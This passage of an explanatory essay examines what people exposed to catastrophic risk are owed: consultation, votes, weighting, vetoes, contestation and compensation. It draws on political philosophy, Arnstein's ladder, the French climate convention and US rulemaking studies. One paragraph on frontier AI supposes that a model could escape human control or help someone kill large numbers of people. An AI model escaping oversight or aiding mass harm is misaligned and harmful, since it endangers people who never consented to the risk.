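# Consultation, vote, veto, contestation and compensation: what people exposed to catastrophic risk are owed

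## What are the different ways of being owed a say?

People who live with a risk that someone else creates often claim a say over it. Examples include residents near a planned nuclear waste store and farmers downstream of another country's dam. Political philosophers usually base this claim on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

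The principle leaves open what kind of influence people should get. They might have a right to speak before the decision, a vote on it, a power to refuse it, a right to have someone review it, or a claim to money. In the broadest sense, a say is any recognised way for people to influence, block, reopen or be compensated for a decision that affects them. Philosophers disagree about whether compensation alone counts as a say.

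### The all-affected principle

The principle began as a rule about guardians. Under a law of the emperor Justinian from 531, several guardians could share responsibility for one child, and a court could not end the arrangement without involving all of them. The law's phrase *quod omnes tangit* ("what touches all") became the short name for the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Medieval lawyers applied the maxim far beyond family law. According to Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015), they used it to justify the power of early parliaments to bind the people they represented. Justinian's text did not mean this, but the essay defends the lawyers' reading because they saw a general idea of fair procedure in a narrow rule. The historian Gaines Post, in *A Romano-Canonical Maxim, 'quod omnes tangit,' in Bracton*, traced the maxim in the work of the medieval English jurist Bracton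 and suggested a link between Bracton's use of it and the royal writs that called representatives to Parliament.

The maxim weakened between Justinian and Bracton. Justinian's wording requires every guardian's approval, which comes close to giving each of them a veto. Bracton dropped the approval requirement and said only that the court must summon everyone concerned. Courts had a practical reason to prefer Bracton's version, since a party away on crusade could otherwise stall a case indefinitely. The maxim has therefore meant both a near-veto and a mere hearing, and its modern descendant is no clearer about which one people are owed.

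The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern version in 1970, arguing that everyone whom a government's decisions affect should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing its awkward consequences. School policy and zoning affect different residents of the same city, which raises the question of whether each issue should have its own electorate. Another question is whether people who pay more tax should get more voice. A friend in Latin America had also told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because those elections affected them.

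Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, followed that thought to its end. In a 2007 essay Goodin asked whether the principle covers the people a decision actually affects or everyone it might affect. Take the people it actually affects. Who they are depends on what the decision turns out to be, and that depends on who took part in making it. A rule that admits only these people therefore cannot tell anyone who may vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the franchise must go to everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. Since almost any government could do something that touches almost anyone, this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", in a line that Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, quotes. (The same essay also considers alternatives to the vote, compensation among them.)

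Goodin has kept to the ideal. *Democratically Binding* (2011) held that in an ideal world democracy could justifiably have no limit on who gets the vote. Goodin now proposes a milder institution in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). It is an extra tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected by a policy across borders has a vote, while local voters still decide local questions. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then fails at its original job of settling where one voting public stops and another starts, because it puts everyone in the same public.

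Archon Fung, a political theorist at Harvard, thinks Goodin abandoned the narrower reading too quickly. Suppose towns A and B each run their own affairs and neither harms the other. Moving the border a few blocks would change who votes in A, and perhaps what A decides, but that is no reason to reject the current border. Now suppose A starts building power plants that send toxins into B. B's residents acquire a claim to influence A's decisions, and the group that makes those decisions should expand to include them. Fung treats the principle as a guide for adjusting membership as effects change, so it does not have to fix one electorate permanently.

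In Fung's own formulation, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. "Organisation" includes companies and charities as well as governments. The formulation doesn't cover a person's intimate choices, so it avoids a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that if four men propose to one woman, nobody thinks all five should vote on whom she marries.

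People exposed to a rare disaster need not be affected regularly before it happens, so their claim to a say depends on being affected "deeply". Fung leaves open which interests are important enough, and the formula sets no minimum probability for a deep effect. A one-in-a-million chance of death is deep if judged by severity but negligible if judged by probability. Anyone who applies the principle to risk has to decide how to treat such cases.

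Fung also defines influence broadly, as any causal effect that people's interests or preferences have on a decision. Workers can influence their wages by bargaining with their employer or by voting for politicians who raise the minimum wage. They can also influence them without acting, if welfare payments are generous enough that they could quit, or if local custom discourages low pay. This definition makes the principle much easier to satisfy, arguably too easy. Fung concedes that influence falls short of democratic control, since a population also influences a dictator who holds back for fear of being overthrown.

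The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people whom the law binds. It offers little to someone who bears the risk of a project in another country but is not bound by that country's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even its best version has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

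The political theorist Anna Stilz makes a more troubling criticism, which Fung and Gray summarise. She doubts that including people protects them. A minority can have every vote it is entitled to and still lose, as the Navajo can within the American electorate. Giving outsiders influence can also undermine a community's ability to govern itself by its own priorities. If Stilz is right about minorities, what kind of say people get matters at least as much as who gets one.

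### Five forms

The forms differ in when they operate, what they can change and who has the last word.

| Form | When it operates | What it can change | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before the decision | What the decision-maker knows and has to answer | The decision-maker |
| Vote, equal or weighted | At the decision | The result, if enough others vote the same way | The voters together |
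| Veto | Before the project starts | Whether it goes ahead | Anyone who refuses |
| Right to contest | Usually after the decision | Whether the decision stands | An independent reviewer |
| Compensation | Before or after the harm | Who bears the cost | The decision-maker on the project; a court, law or contract on the sum |

When people have a right to be consulted, the decision-maker must listen to them but can still go ahead. Fung and Gray mention a related legal obligation for decision-makers to review how their choices affect people, which can work even for those who never speak up.

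A vote is a share in the decision itself. The shares are usually equal, but in a weighted vote they vary with how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle* that the principle requires this weighting.

A veto lets one person or group block a decision, whatever everyone else wants. It preserves the status quo, meaning whatever happens without the decision, including any dangers of leaving things alone.

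A right to contest lets its holder reopen a decision by requiring an independent body to examine it. That body, not the challenger, decides whether the challenge succeeds and, if it does, can suspend or overturn the decision.

Compensation is a claim to payment, either for harm after it happens or for bearing a risk beforehand. The person paid may have no part in the decision.

### One project, 100 people

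Suppose a company wants to build something that affects 100 people. Sixty of them would gain one unit of well-being each, and forty would lose three units each. The gains total 60 and the losses 120, so the group would end up 60 units worse off. These figures exclude the company's profit.

If the forty have only a right to consultation, the company must hear them out and may then build. It might learn something and change the design so that each of them loses two units, or it might change nothing.

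An equal vote passes the project by 60 to 40, because ballots don't record how much each voter cares. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the project loses by 120 to 60. But someone has to measure those stakes, and Goodin points out that asking people how much they stand to lose would invite exaggeration.

With a veto, a single refusal among the forty is enough to block the proposal, even if that person were the only one who stood to lose and would lose almost nothing.

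A right to contest puts the project on hold while the independent body reviews it. If that body can only check whether the company followed the correct procedure, the project will probably resume. If it can consider whether anyone may lawfully impose a three-unit loss on these forty people, it may stop the project for good.

Compensation lets the project go ahead if the losers are paid. Fully compensating the forty losers would cost 120 units. The sixty winners gain only 60 units in total, so the company would have to pay at least 60 from its profit. Paying each loser one unit would cost only 40, but would leave each of them two units worse off than before the project.

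These ways of being owed a say can't simply be ranked from weak to strong, with consultation at the bottom and the veto at the top, as Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation ranks degrees of public power. Changing the numbers in the example shows why. Suppose ninety people gain one unit each and ten lose eight each. An equal vote passes the project 90 to 10, and the weighted vote also passes it, 90 to 80, because the total gain is larger than the total loss. Weighting protected the forty in the original case only because their losses added up to more than the others' gains, so it can't protect a small group whose losses are terrible for each member but smaller in total. A veto would protect the ten. Full compensation would too, if money can make good this kind of loss, and here the winners can afford it because they would owe 80 of the 90 units they gain.

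A veto differs in kind from a vote, because a vote can help get a project built and a veto can only stop it. Suppose the project is a barrier to protect people from flooding. A neighbour with a veto could block it because they dislike how it would change the view, leaving those people at risk.

The forms can also be combined. The forty could have a hearing before a vote, a right to challenge the result and a payment if the challenge fails. Some combinations change the value of their parts. People who hold a veto can sell their consent at a price they set, while people who have only a claim to compensation get whatever a court thinks they lost, whether or not they would have agreed to the deal.

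Whether that claim counts as a say depends partly on whether the company foresees it when deciding whether to build. If the company expects a profit of 100 units and knows it will owe the forty people 120, it will not build. Their interests have then changed the decision without any of them speaking, which is enough for influence under Fung's definition. If the bill comes as a surprise years later, they have not influenced the decision, though they may still welcome the money.

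### Catastrophic and inescapable risk

The losses in the example are certain and countable, and everyone survives to collect a payment. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. A risk is inescapable if the people exposed cannot opt out of it, for example by moving away or refusing a product. A risk can have either property without the other. A dam failure could kill everyone in a valley, but a family with enough money can move away. Traces of a chemical in the world's rainwater are inescapable but, at low enough doses, far from catastrophic.

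Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, a form of solar geoengineering. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Nobody can escape these effects by moving, so on the all-affected principle everyone in the world should have a say. Foreign governments in the novel have no democratic way to object, so several send spies and one sends soldiers.

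Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, raises the question in real life. A few companies build these models. If one of the models escaped human control or helped someone kill large numbers of people, the harm could reach people who had never used it and whose governments have no authority over the company that built it. There is not yet an agreed estimate of the size or probability of that loss, so the arithmetic of the 100-person project does not apply directly.

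## How does being heard differ from having influence?

The best-known criticism of mere consultation is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which defines participation as citizen power. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme that funded plans for poor urban neighbourhoods. She argued that if taking part shifts no power to people who lacked it, it is an "empty ritual" that lets officials claim they considered every side.

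### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs grouped into three bands. She took her examples from three federal programmes of the 1960s: Model Cities; urban renewal, which rebuilt run-down districts; and the anti-poverty programme, which worked through local Community Action agencies.

| Rung | Band | Arnstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents join an advisory committee, where officials lecture them and use their names to promote the plan |
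| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | A baby dies after a hospital doctor sends the family home, and the local agency invites the father to child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | An official in Providence explains in jargon why the white half of a neighbourhood should get four of six playgrounds |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials run surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings |
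| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few hand-picked poor residents sit on a board where others hold the majority |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Philadelphia residents hold five of eleven seats on the policy committee |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents of the Hill district in New Haven hold eleven of 21 seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A neighbourhood corporation runs its own programme with money straight from the funder |

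Consultation counts as tokenism on this scheme because it lets people speak but gives them no power to make anyone heed them. Arnstein called asking for opinions a legitimate step towards full participation, but she objected to officials who do nothing else and then cite attendance at the meeting as proof that people took part.

Her classic case comes from New Haven, where a large and mostly hostile crowd of residents came to a meeting about a Model Cities proposal that the local agency had drawn up without them. The agency's director told them it was only a bid for planning money and that they could get involved later, then called a "vote" on each part, asking who was for or against a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents then demanded control of the programme and eventually won the eleven seats.

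Surveys could mislead even when officials meant well. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted a safe playground, but Arnstein pointed out that most of them didn't know what else was on offer. They asked for something small because they thought they might get it, and might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible.

But one of her own examples of consultation went well. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

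The Denver case supports a common criticism of Arnstein's ladder, that it treats participation purely as a contest over power. The residents gained no seats, but the programme changed because they knew something the planners didn't. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum, writing about patients in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), objected that Arnstein's focus on power leaves out differences in knowledge and expertise, and that some people want to take part for its own sake. Kevin Collins and Ray Ison, who work on environmental policy, argued that people involved in adapting to climate change often disagree about what the problem is, so they have to learn from one another before anyone can usefully argue about who decides.

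A ladder also implies that higher is better. Arnstein herself listed arguments against community control, including cost, fragmented public services and the chance that local opportunists would treat the poor as badly as their predecessors had. She said these were "not to be taken lightly", though she thought the case for community control was just as serious. When a hazard spreads, control by one community may also not protect its neighbours. Giving a town full control over the nuclear waste store it hosts makes the next town down the valley no safer, and that town may be worse off if the host town takes the jobs and accepts a cheaper design.

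The rungs also leave out who takes part, so a board near the top of the ladder could still be unrepresentative. Arnstein acknowledged this and cited a 1968 government study of Model Cities, which found that most local agencies worked with groups that didn't represent their neighbourhoods. The participants came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement to a plan was a poor guide to what the unemployed or the young thought of it.

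### The effect of speaking too late

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people care about a hearing only because it might change the result. If so, a hearing held after the decision should do nothing for them. The researchers gave students a task with a work target. Some students gave their opinions before the experimenter set the target, some gave them only afterwards, and some had no chance to give them. The researchers then asked the students how fair the process had been.

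Students who spoke before the target was set rated the process fairest. Those who spoke after it was set rated the process less fair, but still fairer than students who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Lind's explanation for the rest is that people take being heard as a sign that they have standing in the group, which they value whatever the result.

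This is good news for consultation, but it also makes consultation easy to abuse. A company could decide to build, hold hearings the following week and earn a reputation for fairness without reducing the danger to anyone nearby. A survey in which residents call a hearing fair is therefore weak evidence that the hearing protected them. The stakes in the experiment were also low, since a student who dislikes a work target loses only a little time. People may well be less accepting of a late hearing on a dam above their village.

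Being heard without having influence can also leave people less satisfied than not being heard at all. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Robert Folger, participants worked for pay that someone else divided, and only some could say what division they thought was fair. Among participants whose pay stayed unfairly low throughout, those who could speak were less satisfied than those who couldn't. Folger and colleagues later called this the frustration effect. In 1979 they found that speaking was more likely to reduce satisfaction when participants learned that others also thought the outcome was unfair. People who live near a hazard talk to their neighbours, so they will often know that others share their sense of unfairness.

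This may be partly because being heard raises expectations. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that people who have a voice in a process come to expect the outcome they want. If so, a decision-maker who keeps asking for people's views and never acts on them loses some of their trust each time.

### What became of 149 climate proposals

Expectations were very high in the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. After the Yellow Vest protests against a carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron had 150 people chosen at random to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and, with lawyers helping to put their ideas into legal language, produced 149 proposals.

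Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. He reserved three "wild cards" to reject proposals he couldn't accept, according to Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy. The promise was never realistic, because the constitution gives the government and parliament their own say over legislation, and the prime minister told the members so at their first meeting.

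Three counts of what happened to the French climate convention's proposals give quite different impressions. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* covers the government's bill and executive measures, and reports that the government accepted 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified or watered down 37% and rejected 53%. Carbone 4 found that 18 of the 149 proposals were adopted as written, 105 in part and 26 not at all. In the most recent count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and another 51% in modified form.

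The counts are fairly close on the share of proposals that survived intact, which ranges from 10% to 20%. They differ mostly over the middle group, which ranges from 37% to about 70%. Some of that gap arises because later counts include later measures. Some of it must also come from different judgments about how much a government can change a proposal before it stops being the citizens' proposal. For example, the convention wanted to make energy-saving home renovations compulsory. A subsidy for voluntary renovations could count as a modified version of that proposal, even though it omits the compulsion, which was the boldest part.

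Adoption does not prove influence either, because a government may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Averchenkova and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation here, since several recommendations were not part of the established political debate before the convention met. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones. The convention therefore influenced policy, but mostly where the government was open to its proposals.

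Many of the members still felt let down. When DW spoke to one of them, parliament had not yet debated the bill, which by then contained fewer than half of the proposals. The convention did well compared with an ordinary advisory panel, but its members were judging it by what the president had promised them. Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, a think tank's review of the lessons, warned that future conventions could become mere communication tools.

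### Whose comments change the rules

American federal agencies have stricter duties than Macron did. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish a draft of a proposed rule and invite written public comments. It must then respond to the substantive comments and explain its final rule. If it does not, a court may strike the rule down.

Comments change some rules under this system. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists studies that found such changes at the Federal Reserve, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the departments of Labor and Transportation, among others. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. That figure overstates commenters' influence a little because it includes requests to clarify wording.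 Agencies granted more than half of those requests, but a significantly smaller share of requests for substantive changes.

A comment's influence depends heavily on who writes it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters.

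A much larger study, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), covers the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the American overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It draws on all 264,709 comments on those rules and identifies more than 6,000 organisations that lobbied. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments in the explanation that precedes a final rule. Having more members didn't help an organisation. Consultation may therefore serve large exposed populations poorly, since their numbers are often their main advantage.

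Carpenter and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of wealth to the legal and technical skill that money can buy. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it. If this is right, poorer groups would gain more from free lawyers and engineers than from limits on political donations. But Carpenter and colleagues also cite an earlier study of thousands of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, in which an organisation's resources made no apparent difference to its success.

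Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, used a finer measure of influence at the SEC. They studied 25 corporate governance rules and more than 6,600 letters about them, tracing each material change in a final rule to the letters that the SEC cited when discussing it. A letter from a public company received 69% more citations than one from an academic. It also led to about 0.35 more changes in the direction its writer wanted, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction. The gap remained after accounting for the letters' length and sophistication, which makes it less likely that skill explains most of the difference. Du, Huang and colleagues think the SEC gives weight to companies partly because companies can afford to sue, and courts threw out SEC rules after such challenges in 2011, 2023 and 2024. The letters may also be part of a wider campaign that includes private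 meetings.

Over 96% of companies' letters favoured less oversight of managers or more discretion for them, compared with about 8% of letters from individuals. When a company got its way on such a point, its own share price tended to fall once the final rule came out, apparently because investors believed that the managers had gained at the shareholders' expense. This suggests that companies did not win because they knew more, and that a successful commenter can harm even the people it supposedly speaks for.

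Ordinary people mostly comment through mass campaigns. The EPA received over a million comments on a 2014 proposal about which waters federal law protects, and Brookings' *More than spam* reports that about 90% were identical letters from organised campaigns. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, Prasad describes a study of about 1,000 such campaigns on 21 EPA rules. The agency responded to most of the comments, as a matter of procedure, but the campaigns didn't change the substance of the final rules. Holm and Goodwin (2025) suggest this is because individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, whereas organised interests send enormous submissions that seem designed to build a record for a later lawsuit.

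### The case for consultation

Much of this evidence counts against badly run consultation, and defenders can fairly say that the remedy is to run it better. They can also point out that, as in Denver, the people affected often know things that planners don't. Residents below a dam have no special insight into how likely it is to fail, but they know which bridge floods first and which neighbours couldn't get out at night without help. An evacuation plan that leaves out such facts can get people killed. It is less certain how well consultation gets this knowledge to decision-makers. *Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* examined one major EPA rule and found that members of Congress and industry groups did the most to change which research the agency cited.

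Consultation can also make officials give reasons on points they would rather have skipped. Judge-Lord, in *Conclusion*, found that US agencies were much more likely to discuss who would bear the burdens of a rule when commenters raised the issue, and more likely still when many commenters did. This result is more favorable to mass participation than Prasad's, but the two are compatible because Judge-Lord measured what agencies discussed, and an agency can add a page on environmental justice without changing the rule. That page still has some value because it gives critics an official argument to challenge.

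The best argument for consultation may be that it can include almost anyone. Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, which is hard to organise. A hearing can be held without first deciding who gets a vote, and a foreigner or a child can submit a comment without diluting anyone's vote. Attention is still limited, however, and staff in one case received a million letters about water. Powerful bodies will also agree to consult people when they would refuse to share the decision. Governments have agreed to consult neighbouring states about dangerous projects, and AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave, while keeping the final decision for themselves.

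### What turns a hearing into influence

A hearing is more likely to change a decision under these conditions:

- It takes place while the decision is still open.
- The decision-maker has a duty to answer.
- The answer includes published reasons.
- Ignoring people, or answering them badly, has a cost.

Philadelphia shows how much timing can matter. The city presented its Model Cities application, more than 400 pages long, at a hastily called meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. They refused and got a couple of weeks to review it. They then wrote a new section on participation that replaced their advisory role with shared power, and the city sent that section to Washington word for word. A month later, the application would have been finished and they could only have complained about it. The deadline is even stricter for an irreversible project, because objections that arrive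 after a release or the flooding of a valley can at best influence the next project.

The French government has a duty to answer the Haut Conseil pour le Climat (2025), an official body that assesses the country's climate policy. It has six months to set out what it has done and plans to do in response to the council's recommendations. The citizens' convention had a promise from the president instead. Giraudet (2022) and the other researchers who observed the convention called for a stronger commitment structure to determine how the authorities follow up on an assembly's proposals. A duty to answer doesn't guarantee much on its own, because authorities can fulfil it by rejecting a proposal, and the EPA responded to most mass comments without changing its rules.

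Published reasons make a refusal easier to challenge, and they let outsiders check who gets their way. Du and colleagues could trace rule changes to particular comment letters only because the SEC names the letters in its final rules. If a company takes comments privately and then announces a decision, outsiders can't trace the decision to particular comments.

The threat of consequences for ignoring people seems to do the most to make the other conditions effective. Companies that write to the SEC can sue it. The community leaders in Philadelphia had threatened to mobilise a protest against the city's application, which put federal money at risk. Arnstein estimated that only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents. A family living with a risk created by a company in another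 country will seldom be able to make a comparable threat.

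## What does a vote give an affected person, and should it be weighted?

A vote gives an affected person a share in the decision, which a comment does not, because an official can read a letter and do nothing about it but has to count a ballot. That share does not protect the voter from the result. If sixty people vote for a project and forty vote against it, the forty face the same danger as if nobody had asked them.

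A story in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) shows how little control one ballot gives. A slave's condition improves in stages. The master becomes kinder, then allows free days, and by the last stage a group decides by vote and counts the slave's ballot along with its own. That ballot matters only if the others are exactly tied. Nozick asks which step ended the slavery. The story is a little unfair to democracy, since every other voter's ballot also matters only in a tie.

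### How often one vote decides

Suppose *n* other people vote yes or no on a project, where *n* is an even number and each person is equally likely to vote either way. One more voter decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. The others can vote in 2ⁿ equally likely ways, and n!/((n/2)!)² of these are exact splits, so the chance of a tie is n!/((n/2)!)² divided by 2ⁿ. For large *n*, Stirling's approximation for factorials, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)ⁿ, reduces this to:

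√(2/(πn))

With 100 other voters the chance is about 8%. With a million it is about 1 in 1,250, and with 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, it is about 1 in 110,000.

The last figure is surprisingly high, but it falls sharply if opinion leans even slightly one way. If each of the 8 billion people has a 50.01% chance of voting yes, the expected lead for yes is 1.6 million votes, while random variation typically shifts the lead by only about 90,000. The chance of a tie is then below 1 in 10⁷⁴.

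Neither calculation describes real elections well. The coin-flip model predicts a typical margin of about 0.1 percentage points in an election with a million voters. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that real margins are usually much larger, and that none of about 20,000 contested US House elections over a century was a tie. The 50.01% version makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes someone knows the exact lean in advance.

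In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord derives a minimum chance of a tie from weaker assumptions. Suppose there are *n* voters, and a forecast of the vote share has a single peak, on the favourite's side, and gives the underdog a probability *p* of winning. Bigger wins for the underdog are then less likely than smaller ones, so an exact tie is at least as likely as the average of the underdog's possible winning results. There are about *n*/2 of these, with a total probability of *p*, so the chance of a tie is at least about 2*p*/*n*. For 8 billion voters and an underdog with a 10% chance of winning, that is 1 in 40 billion.

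Election data also point to a vote's chance of being decisive shrinking as 1/n. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it. The model implies that a vote in an electorate 100 times larger is ten times less likely to decide the result, but in the real elections it was roughly 100 times less likely. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that even in the states where a vote mattered most, its chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election was about 1 in 10 million.

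Voting can be worthwhile even when one vote is very unlikely to change the result, because the total benefit of a better result grows with the population as the chance of causing it shrinks. Andrew Gelman's post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes Ord's rule of thumb that a vote does more good than harm, roughly, when the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate winning than the voter loses by voting. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* defends a similar condition, in which the average gain must be at least twice the voter's loss. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (2023) accepts that the usual dismissal of voting is too hasty but argues that this defence overstates the case.

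All of these arguments count the benefits to everyone, but a person exposed to a risk may want something else, such as protection for themselves. A vote can be a decent way to help other people while giving the voter almost no protection. Suppose the world votes on a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and one vote has a 1 in 8 billion chance of stopping it. Voting no reduces the voter's own risk of death by about 1 in 800 billion. It also saves one hundredth of a life on average, because the project would kill 80 million people in expectation.

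### Standing and numbers

A vote also marks its holder as an equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), call this a recognitional interest, meaning an interest in having others recognise you as capable of running your own life. This is one reason they think publicly ranking ordinary adults by moral competence would be harmful. The value of this recognition does not shrink as the electorate grows, so someone excluded from a vote of 8 billion people has good reason to feel insulted, even though they lose almost no power. But recognition does not make anyone safer.

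Voters can raise their chance of deciding a result by voting as a bloc. If nine voters each flip a coin, each has a 27% chance of deciding the result. If three of them agree to follow the majority within their trio, each member's chance rises to 39%, while the chance for each of the six outsiders falls to 16%. Gelman and colleagues find that this pattern holds in general under the coin-flip model, where blocs raise their members' chances, lower everyone else's and lower the average. In a model of such blocs, Gelman found that the best size for the members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 people in an electorate of a million.

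People who live near the same hazard may not need such an agreement, because they already want the same thing. If 100 of them vote together and 10,000 other people vote by coin flip, the 100 get their way about 84% of the time with only 1% of the votes. Real electorates are less evenly balanced, so this overstates what a small bloc can do, but exposed people clearly do better by organising than by each voting alone.

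### The case for weighting votes by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are right only when people have roughly equal amounts at stake. Their principle is that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests, which include far more than money. People with nothing at stake get no vote, even if they feel strongly about the issue.

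Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that weighting votes by how much each person has at stake shows more respect for people than equality does. If a whole country votes on a matter that affects one village, everyone has the same power, but people who barely care can outvote the villagers. Local government already avoids this in a crude way by giving residents a vote and outsiders none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that every election so far has used unequal weights, since outsiders' votes have a weight of zero.

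Weighting should also produce better results. The original 100-person project lost the weighted vote 120 to 60. Because each person's weight is the amount they stand to gain or lose, the option with the greater total benefit wins as long as people vote in their own interest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove this for a version of the rule that can also give extra weight to people who are badly off. Their rule prevents voting cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

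A vote is useful even when officials already know how much each person has at stake, because it shows whether each person is for or against a project. For example, officials can know that a dam matters enormously to the people in a valley without knowing whether those people fear a flood more than they want the electricity.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also favor proportional votes, but on the grounds of autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted, so weighting gives each person their way on the proposal that matters most to them.

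Angell and Huseby argue that a person's voting weight on a decision should depend only on how that decision affects them. They reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the issues that affect them. A family living near a dam, a chemical plant and a waste store, for example, would have to divide its voting power among the three under Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, but would have full weight on each under Angell and Huseby's.

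They also criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for giving priority to the badly off, worrying that someone slightly disadvantaged but barely affected could outweigh someone whose whole life plan depends on the result. This seems to misread the formula, which measures how far the decision changes a person's situation and counts a given change for more if the person is worse off. Being poor does not add weight by itself. If the formula takes square roots of well-being, for example, a person who falls from 100 to 64 gets a weight of 2 (10 minus 8), while a much poorer person who falls from 25 to 24 gets about 0.1. They object more convincingly that someone has to choose how much priority the badly off get, and people disagree about that as much as about anything in politics.

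### Who measures the stakes?

If people report their own stakes, they have a reason to exaggerate, as Goodin warned. Officials could instead use a visible measure, such as distance from a dam, but that would miss a farmer who lives on a hill and whose crops are all in the valley. More detailed measures would need information about people's health, income and plans, and Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting it might invade people's privacy.

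A person's stake is even harder to measure when it is a risk. Suppose a company's engineers put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million and the residents' experts put it at one in a thousand. The weight of the residents' votes then varies by a factor of 1,000 depending on whom the officials believe, and that disagreement may be the reason for holding a vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that weighting works only if people already agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much, and how to balance those interests fairly, which are the questions politics is mostly about.

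The same essay describes earlier systems of unequal votes. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters once had between one and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided voters into three classes by tax, and the top two, about 13–20% of adult men, could dominate its politics. Defenders argued that people with more property had more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that property is the wrong measure of a person's stake, since losing a tenth of a fortune may matter less than losing a home. But the people who choose the measure will usually have power already, and they may again choose one that favours them.

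Unequal votes can also insult people even when their stakes are measured fairly. A resident with one vote may resent a neighbour who has five, whatever the official explanation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is a greater insult to let unaffected people outvote those with much to lose, and they are probably right about very local dangers. But if everyone stands to lose their life, weighting makes little difference because the weights are nearly equal.

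### Weight is not power

Even if voting weights are measured perfectly, people may not have power in proportion to them. Suppose three towns vote on a shared project. Town A has 50 votes, Town B has 49 and Town C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass.

| Town | Votes | Winning combinations that would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | A and B; A and C; all three |
| B | 49 | A and B |
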